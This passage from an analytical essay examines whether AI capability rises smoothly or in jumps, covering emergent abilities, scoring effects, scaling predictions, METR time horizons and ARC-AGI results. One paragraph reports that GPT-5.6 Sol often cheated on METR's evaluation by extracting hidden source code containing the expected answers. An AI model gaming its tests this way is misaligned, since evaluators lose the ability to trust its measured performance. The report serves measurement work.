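The simple end of the spectrum is decades old. In 1991, neural language models could make a verb agree with its subject in new sentences, even with another noun in between, as in "The keys that Anna lost were". Deciding whether "bank" means a riverside or a business requires more context, and staying on an article's topic requires context spread over many sentences. A Winograd schema is closer to a few-shot prompt, because its opening words set up a temporary fact that the model must use to work out what "it" refers to. Parallel sentences, such as "Maria plays the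 cello. Tom plays the drums", are closer still, because they repeat a relation with new items.

Olsson and colleagues' measure counts all these uses of context, since each makes later tokens easier to predict. This probably explains why the gap was already above zero before induction heads formed. Counting them all as in-context learning also poses a problem for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who treat in-context learning as what separates general systems from narrow ones. If Lampinen and colleagues are right, a phone keyboard that adjusts its suggestions to the last few words does a little in-context learning.

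This definition is broad enough to include a program that merely counts words, so a critic could call it empty. Lampinen and colleagues accept that such a program adapts to context in a basic way, but point out that it doesn't generalise in any interesting way. For them, the important question is how far a model can generalise beyond its training data. They also defend the word "learning", arguing that a model has learned something if it reads the definition of a new word and then uses it to answer questions, and that working out what the pronoun "it" refers to in a new story is only a small step from that.

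The argument is persuasive about the tasks, but it doesn't show that a model moves along the spectrum at an even pace, or that one mechanism gradually extends from pronouns to few-shot prompts. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that different uses of context may share circuits, but they cite a study in which the heads that extracted a task from instructions were mostly different from those that extracted it from examples.

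### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

Both descriptions could be true if, as Michaud and colleagues propose, networks learn skills in discrete chunks. Suppose that every prediction needs one skill, and that the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k². The first skill is then needed for 61% of predictions, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. The loss on a prediction is 1 until the network learns the skill it needs, and 0 afterwards. Suppose also that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used, so that the network learns the kth skill at time k².

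| Training time | Skills learned | Average loss | Drop caused by the latest skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.392 | 0.608 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.240 | 0.152 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.110 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.058 | 0.006 |
| 400 | 20 | 0.030 | 0.0015 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.006 | 0.00006 |

Every skill in the table arrives all at once, but after the first few, the average loss follows a smooth curve, close to 0.61 divided by the square root of the training time. Only the earliest steps are large enough to see. Learning to add three-digit numbers, for example, would not visibly change the average. The bump that Olsson and colleagues found may be one of the visible steps, since repetition is so common in text that learning to exploit it affects the average.

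Michaud and colleagues produced this pattern in a small network trained on 500 versions of a puzzle about strings of bits, some much more common than others. The loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at different times for different versions, while the total loss fell smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* offers some evidence of the same pattern in language models. Its method splits each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved, then groups pieces of text whose loss changed in the same way. Some of these groups correspond to recognisable skills, each with its own breakthrough.

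The pattern in the table is less clear in real language. When Michaud and colleagues compared models of different sizes, the loss on some tokens fell in one drop, but on most it fell at several sizes, as if several skills contributed. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that a jump on one task can't show whether the network has learned one reusable skill or several partial ones. The theory also fits training time less well than model size. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), it usually underestimates how fast loss falls as training continues.

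A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that generality grew gradually, because skills that arrive one at a time can produce the same curve. The sudden formation of induction heads is poor evidence for a threshold, since it also happens in two-layer models, which nobody would call general. A better test would be to count how many unfamiliar tasks a model can do from a prompt at different points in training. That count might not rise steadily. When Wen and colleagues gave two saved copies of one model the same further training in mathematics, the copy saved at 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on a set of hard science questions, while the later copy, saved at 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8%.

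## Do abilities jump as models grow, or do only the scores jump?

GPT-3 usually got three-digit sums right, while the next-largest model in its series rarely did. Researchers soon found similar contrasts between small and large models from other developers. Some concluded that new abilities appear unpredictably as models grow. Others thought the models improved steadily and the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

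### Abilities found only in large models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected the known cases and defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. It argued that extending the trend in smaller models' scores would not have predicted such an ability. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large systems can have properties that their parts do not.

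Wei and colleagues looked for few-shot tasks on which models scored no better than chance up to some size, then well above chance beyond that size. They showed eight examples, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, using results from five families of models. Four of the examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. They also called a prompting or training method emergent if it helped only models above a certain size.

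| Ability or method | Model family | Size at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Working step by step on paper, for eight-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million weights |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, for maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Exam questions in 30 subjects (part of the MMLU test) | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (all of MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
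| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion |

WiC is their best example of a failure that scale alone overcame. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training on next-token prediction. PaLM had the same general design and training objective, but its largest version did better than chance.

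These sizes depend on the model as well as the task. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data. The sizes also depend on what counts as having an ability. The table lists three-digit arithmetic as an ability of GPT-3's 13-billion-weight version, although that version got fewer than one sum in ten right. Someone who needed correct sums would have needed the largest version.

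Wei and colleagues anticipated the objection that strict marking produces the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that strict marking fully explained the jumps, because they also saw sharp rises on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake.

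### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the objection into a testable theory. Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights, N, grows:

```
loss per token = (N/c)^α, where α is negative
p(one token correct) = exp(−loss per token)
p(all L tokens correct) ≈ p(one token correct)^L
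```

The last line treats mistakes on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false, but it gives curves of the right shape. For example, an answer might be ten tokens long, and each model in a series might make half as many errors per token as the one before.

| Error per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
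| 40% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 2 | 11% |
| 10% | 1 | 35% |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 2.5% | 0.25 | 78% |

The number of wrong tokens halves at every step, while the share of perfect answers rises from almost nothing to more than three quarters. The last column climbs steeply rather than jumping, but it looks like a jump if researchers test too few models or ask too few questions. Someone who tested only the first and fourth models would see scores of 0.6% and 60%. On a test of 100 questions, the first model would have a 55% chance of getting none right, in which case it would seem to lack the ability entirely.

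The formula accounts well for one of the best-known cases. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores for three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If every answer has three digits and mistakes are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of each score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. It rose 21 points when the model doubled in size and another 50 points over nearly four further doublings, so nothing unusual seems to have happened between the last two models.

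Schaeffer and colleagues made three predictions and tested them on four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion weights. The models had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers.

- A measure that gives partial credit should improve smoothly with size. They counted how many tokens one would have to insert, delete or change to correct each answer, and this number fell smoothly. The answers were the same ones that had shown a jump under all-or-nothing marking.
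- With enough test questions, small models should turn out to get some answers exactly right. They did, and more often than chance would allow.
- Longer answers should reduce the share of perfect answers by a roughly constant factor per token, but add wrong tokens at a roughly constant rate. Both patterns appeared.

Schaeffer and colleagues then surveyed BIG-Bench and found that at most five of its 39 main scoring methods showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, exact match and multiple-choice marking accounted for more than 92% of cases. Multiple-choice marking can also create a jump, because it gives a point only if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, a model gets nothing if it gives the correct one a probability of 49%, and full marks at 51%. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the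 Brier score, which measures how far all the probabilities are from the truth, the model's jumps disappeared.

They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only images rebuilt within a strict margin of error, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks.

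The image experiment shows that the way a test is scored can create a jump, but not that scoring created all the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still describes the question as contested.

### Abilities that begin at a certain loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks where even partial credit did not reveal steady improvement, which suggests that marking does not explain every jump. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared them by pretraining loss instead of size. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, and models with the same loss performed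 about equally well.

On eight of the twelve tests, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and school maths problems in each language, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose.

Du and colleagues repeated the exam tests with two continuous measures. The probability that models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but they argue that this early improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing and gives each a probability of 25% gets a Brier score of

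```
(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75
```

where lower is better. A model that is always certain of option A scores 0 when A is correct and 2 when it isn't. If A is correct a quarter of the time, its average is 1.5. It could therefore halve its Brier score just by becoming less certain. Before the threshold, the models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75. The same effect could explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement, since Schaeffer and colleagues relied on the Brier score there.

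This is good evidence that some abilities have a real starting point, but scores don't jump there. They are flat until loss falls to 2.2, then rise gradually as it falls further. Someone who had seen only the flat part would be surprised by the rise, but no model in the series would be much better than the one before.

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result in small models that had to recall earlier sequences. Larger models gained the abilities after fewer training examples, but models of nearly every size gained each one at about the same loss. Loss also depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens, so we can't use the 2.2 threshold from Du and colleagues' models to work out when GPT-3 or a current frontier model passed the same point.

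### The same training with a different random seed

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and, usually, the random order of its training data. Because training is expensive, developers usually train only one large model of each size, so a published curve can't show how much of its shape is due to chance.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on addition, using 200 different seeds at each model size. The training sums had up to 35 digits, and the test sums had 40. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some models succeeding on the longer sums and others almost always failing. The most common result changed abruptly at a certain size, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually.

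Suppose a small, a medium and a large model have a 20%, 50% and 80% chance of learning a skill. If a developer trains one of each, there is a 64% chance that the results show a single clean jump, either from small to medium or from medium to large. The jump would be real, in the sense that one model has the skill and a smaller one lacks it. But another developer using the same methods might see it at a different size.

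The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each model on a continuous measure, its loss on the digit it predicted worst, so all-or-nothing marking did not explain them. They found the same pattern when they reset the last layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion weights, and retrained it 80 times on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, some versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. With the same data, every version of a model three times the size learned the format. This shows that luck can decide whether a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, which is a less impressive skill than knowing the answers.

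The addition experiment also revealed a minimum size. No network with fewer than three layers could handle the longer sums, but some with three layers could. Most three-layer networks still failed, so a researcher who trained only one network of each size might have placed the minimum much higher. Zhao and colleagues conclude that both sides of the dispute are partly wrong. Individual models do either learn or fail to learn some skills, but the size at which one first succeeds isn't necessarily the size the skill requires.

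### Can researchers predict abilities from smaller models?

Wei and colleagues' definition implies that emergent abilities are unpredictable, and Schaeffer and colleagues held that the right measure would make them predictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this at Apple with 130 training runs, models of up to 17 billion weights and twelve standard tests. They fitted a simple formula to each test:

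```
−log Q = A / C^α
```

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and C is training compute. The researchers estimate A and α from smaller models. Suppose −log Q starts at 4 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. Accuracy then goes from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%, so one smooth law produces a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off.

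The formula predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute than any used to fit it. It was wrong by about 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on school maths problems. But the researchers fitted it only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. So they showed that they could predict how an ability grows once it is visible, but did not show that they could predict when it will appear. The largest gap in compute they tested was also only about half the gap between GPT-3 and the next-largest model in its series.

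Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) were less optimistic in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%) as pretraining loss fell. Performance jumped suddenly on some of the others, but on the rest it got worse, rose before falling, or showed no clear trend. The curves also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, one study found an irregular curve and another found a clean one, but the studies differed in the number of answer options, among other things.

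Better prediction methods may not need a simple formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to predict a model's future scores from its earlier ones and from its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. A model's performance can depend on how much context it gets as well as on its size and compute, so *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the length of the prompt to the prediction.

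Once a score has started to rise, researchers can often predict it a modest distance ahead. That is more than Wei and colleagues' definition would suggest, but researchers are still far from being able to list what a much larger model will do.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

Both sides of this dispute treat emergence as a question about the shape of a curve, but the word usually means something else in other sciences. In *Emergence*, a review that ranges from physics to sociology, McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that a whole system has and its individual parts lack, such as the shininess of a piece of gold. McKenzie adds that nobody has established whether discontinuity or unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for a property to be emergent in this sense.

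Krakauer and colleagues ask for evidence from inside the model. On their view, a system has an emergent property when a short description using a few new variables can predict its behaviour without tracking all the small parts. Engineers, for example, can predict the flow of water from its pressure and mass without following each molecule. Such a description can appear gradually. An abrupt improvement doesn't prove that one exists, because a program can also start working suddenly when a programmer adds the final line.

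By this standard, a rise in test scores is not enough, whether sharp or smooth. OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, is a better candidate. It seemed to form an internal representation of the board, although a later study described this as a large collection of separate rules of thumb. Task vectors, which summarise the examples in a prompt, may be another candidate.

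Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator has many capabilities, but they don't consider it intelligent, because it can't see an analogy between two of its methods or adapt one to a new purpose. They define intelligence as solving many problems with a few compact ideas and little effort, or "less is more". The inverse square law, for instance, lets a physicist apply one idea to gravity, electric charge and sound. They think language models have at best shown emergent capability. Their disagreement with Agüera y Arcas is partly about what "intelligence" means, since he judges systems by what they can do and not by how efficiently they do it. But they also make an empirical claim, that models lack compact, reusable ideas, which researchers can investigate by studying the models' internal workings.

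### Does smooth improvement make general intelligence continuous?

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig drew from Schaeffer and colleagues' work the much broader conclusion that "general intelligence is continuous". Small models fail every problem on a test of five-digit arithmetic, they wrote, while a large enough model gets most of them right. If the test also included shorter numbers and gave credit for each correct digit, scores would rise gradually. They suggested that the apparent gap in intelligence between humans and other apes might also be an illusion.

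Their example combines two changes to the test. Giving credit for each correct digit reveals gradual progress at a single skill. Adding easier problems averages several skills, and that average could look smooth even if a model learned each skill abruptly. The evidence comes from particular tests, mostly of arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure general intelligence. Du and colleagues later found abilities that appeared only past a certain point, even on a continuous measure.

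A better argument for the same conclusion works even if Wei and colleagues were right about every jump. The abilities and methods they listed appeared at many different sizes, from 40 million to 540 billion weights, so the number of things a model could do still grew gradually. Generality would appear suddenly with size only if many abilities began at about the same point. The closest thing to evidence for this is Du and colleagues' finding that four tests shared a threshold, but those tests covered only exams and school maths, and the same models were already improving on eight other tests before they reached that threshold.

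The strongest objection to the smooth measures is that they may not measure what users need. A bank account number with one wrong digit is as useless as one with five. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that fails at 5% of steps finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 1% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 0.1%, 90%. So a smooth fall in errors per step can make a fairly sudden difference to someone who wants a long job done without supervision. The share of finished jobs is therefore a better guide than partial credit to whether to rely on a model, though partial credit is better for forecasting.

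In other work, errors matter less. A draft letter with two clumsy sentences still saves time, and a programmer can often test a model's code and ask for a correction. Jobs also vary in length. If errors are independent, a model that fails at 10% of steps has an even chance of finishing a job of about 7 steps. At 5% the figure is about 14 steps, and at 2.5% about 27. Each halving of the error rate makes longer jobs feasible, so a model's overall usefulness may grow gradually even though each job becomes feasible over a fairly narrow range of error rates. A threshold such as Gubrud's, the replacement of people throughout industry, depends on the longest and most error-sensitive jobs, so it could come late and look abrupt.

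Wei and colleagues noticed that smooth progress can also have a sudden effect on how researchers see models. The scores of GPT-3 and later models rose along smooth, predictable curves, but researchers' view of these models changed abruptly when they beat specially trained systems on some tests. The field began to move from building a separate model for each task to using one general-purpose model for many.

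In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng used the mirage argument to argue that harmful abilities, including deception, will develop gradually and leave "plenty of time" to spot problems. Spotting them in time requires testers to know in advance which measure will show early progress, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues chose theirs after others had reported the jumps. It also requires developers to increase scale in small steps. If a developer's next model is ten times larger than its last, the whole steep part of a smooth curve may fall between the two releases.

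## Has overall capability climbed smoothly from 2023 to 2026?

For people who use AI or make rules about it, calendar time matters more than training time or model size. Overall capability rose from 2023 to 2026 with no long pause, but on most measures the pace picked up in 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering. On a few tests, models went from almost complete failure to near-perfect scores in 18 months or less.

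### Putting many tests on one scale

No single test can measure progress over the whole period. The exam questions that GPT-4 found hard in 2023 are too easy to distinguish between the models of 2026, and GPT-4 would have scored close to zero on many of the tests that now distinguish between them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview* of the index.

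The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the calculation estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In a simple version, a model with capability C gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty D:

```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))
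```

The number a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. The oldest model scores 50% on the easy one. A newer model scores 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. The newest model is tested only on the hard one and scores 50%. If we set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, the oldest model's capability is 0 and the newer model's is 2. The newer model's 12% score then puts the hard benchmark's difficulty at 4, so the newest model's capability is also 4. The oldest and newest models are therefore 4 units apart, although they were never tested on the same benchmark.

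The units on Epoch AI's scale are a convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so a model with 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5 in any useful sense. The index also averages over so many tests that a sudden change on one of them barely affects the score.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164 and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 162. The top score rose by 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to GPT-5 (August 2025), or about 1.4 points a month, and by 16 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 1.2 a month. By this measure Astra continued the existing trend, even though its release prompted several declarations that AGI had arrived. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics alone, but its 164 on software engineering was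 below Fable 5.1's 167.

### A faster pace from 2024

The climb was slower before mid-2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: the ECI, the length of tasks that models can finish, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and tested how well each curve predicted the next six months. They then added one more data point and repeated the fitting and testing.

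The first three measures gave strong evidence that progress from 2023 onward sped up instead of following a single straight line. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

A one-off rise in level is a problem for the gradual view, which holds that no single step was decisive. But on any one measure, several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so we can't be certain from the data whether progress jumped or accelerated smoothly. Even if it jumped, the jump had several parts, because over the same few months developers expanded reinforcement learning, let models do more computation per question, and trained them to produce reasoning text. Epoch AI could not separate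 these changes.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, possibly because developers had not aimed their recent training at its unusual conditions. The index also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics tasks, where a computer can check the answers. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated in the same way.

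### The length of task that models can finish

METR's measure is easier to interpret than the ECI because its unit is human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as the human time rises. The model's "50% time horizon" is the human time at which that chance is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, and that the model usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

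| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The first five figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the sixth from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last comes from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). METR's update added much longer tasks, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

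In the data METR published in January 2026, the horizon doubled every 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023, and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, for the November update. The essay *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. By late 2026, the doubling time was still well below the earlier seven months.

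Forecasters can still misjudge an exponential trend if its rate changes. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, and put 40 hours, about a working week, at the 80th percentile of her forecast. Models reached 40 hours weeks before the year ended. Forecasts could also be too high. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs would bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. Progress was somewhat faster after that, but there were no very large jumps.

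Some of the speed-up in 2024 may come from METR's choice of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. For AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons passed through this easy range between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easy range can't explain the later growth, from about one hour to twelve in a year, because that growth was on much longer tasks.

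The exact horizon lengths are much less certain than the trend. METR had few long tasks, and it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and from May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In a March note, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

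Cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the tests, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

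An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, which is why most criticism of the horizons doesn't undermine it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It did not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and the doubling time wrong too.

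### Do different abilities still rise together?

Giving each model a single index number assumes that abilities are correlated. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a common factor, g, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in 39 language models from February 2019 to December 2025, using their scores on 14 benchmarks.

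The tool for this is principal component analysis. It first puts all the tests on an equal footing by measuring each score as a distance from that test's average, in units of that test's usual spread. It then looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, which is the first component. If models that are good at one test are good at all of them, this single number captures most of the differences between models. For K tests that all have the same correlation r with each other, the share it captures is

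```
share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K
```

The share is 20% if the five tests are unrelated (r = 0) and 100% if they rank models in the same order and by the same margins (r = 1).

Only 42% of the possible scores existed, so the main analysis covers the 19 models that had scores on all five core tests, which cover general exam questions, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component captured 90% of the variance, compared with 40 to 60% for typical sets of human tests. The share is high partly because newer models are better at everything. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, it was still 77%, so a model that was unusually good at one test for its date was usually also good at the others.

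Krakauer also claims that the common factor has since weakened. He divided the models into four periods and repeated the analysis on four of the tests.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

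He attributes the fall to specialisation. In 2023 every developer relied on larger models and more data, but later they diverged, with reasoning models, tools and training aimed at code.

Four models are too few to support the last figure. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would give a first component of roughly 60% on average by chance, so a share of 64% is compatible with almost any true structure. Krakauer says the standard check for a second factor can't be applied to this group, and no second factor passed it in any of the larger ones. The earlier fall rests on eight models and then seven. A correlation of 0.90 measured on eight models has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.53 to 0.98, which includes 0.73. Test ceilings, rather than specialisation, could also explain the lower correlations. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on several of these tests, and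 when scores bunch near the ceiling, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers every correlation.

Krakauer also finds that most of the correlations left after subtracting the common factor are negative, averaging −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces most of the negative correlation. If five tests contribute equally to the common factor, a model's remaining scores must add up to zero, and if those remaining scores are equally spread on each test, the average correlation is exactly −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than the average, because competition mathematics stays linked to science, and school mathematics to programming.

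Even if the factor has weakened, the models need not have become less general. Two models might once have been able to do 100 tasks each, with one slightly better at all of them. If a year later each can do 300 tasks, but one is better at law and the other at chemistry, the common factor has weakened even though both models have become far broader. Krakauer's G measures how consistently some models outperform others across tasks, so it could be just as strong among models that did badly at everything, provided some were consistently less bad than others.

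Researchers also disagree about what a strong common factor represents. In a 2024 study of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, which Krakauer summarises, Ilić and Gignac found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it "artificial general achievement" rather than intelligence. Psychologists distinguish crystallised ability, which is accumulated knowledge and practised skill, from fluid ability, which is the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems. Ilić and Gignac thought the benchmarks showed crystallised ability and gave little evidence of fluid ability. All the models had learned from much the same internet text, so a model that had absorbed more of it would do better on every exam without reasoning any better. On that reading, the climb in a general index up to 2024 was largely a climb in accumulated knowledge and practised skill. Testing whether fluid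 ability also rose requires problems that the training text doesn't cover.

### Two tests that models soon passed

The ARC-AGI tests, devised by the AI researcher François Chollet, consist of such problems. In the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few examples of a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new case. *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), by Chollet and colleagues, reports that o3, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored 3%. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also holds a competition for programs that work offline. The winning score on ARC-AGI-2 in that competition rose from 24% to 91% in a year, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), so the improvement was not confined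 to the largest developers' models.

Steady progress could produce a rise from 3% to 95.8% in 18 months, even though it looks like a jump. In the formula behind capability indices, a constant gain in capability multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor. The odds went from about 1 to 32 to about 23 to 1, equivalent to doubling about every eight weeks. At that rate, a model that started at 3% would score 22% after six months, 72% after twelve and 96% after eighteen. Most of the rise falls in the middle six months, which makes smooth improvement look abrupt, as strict marking also can.

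Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to fit to a smooth climb. The benchmark places a model in a small interactive world with no instructions or stated goal, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup on 3 September. If we treat these scores as pass rates, the odds of success doubled about every three weeks, much faster than on ARC-AGI-2. The comparison is rough because ARC-AGI-3 also rewards using few actions.

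Scores on both tests began near zero by design, because the tests' makers chose tasks that people find easy and current models can't do. That is sensible for a test meant to expose weaknesses, but it makes years of general improvement look sudden. Once a test is famous, developers also have a reason to work on the skills it needs. ARC-AGI scores are therefore good evidence that models can now do something they recently could not, but poor evidence of how fast overall capability has grown.

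Astra's score also depended heavily on the software around the model, known as the harness.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% | – |

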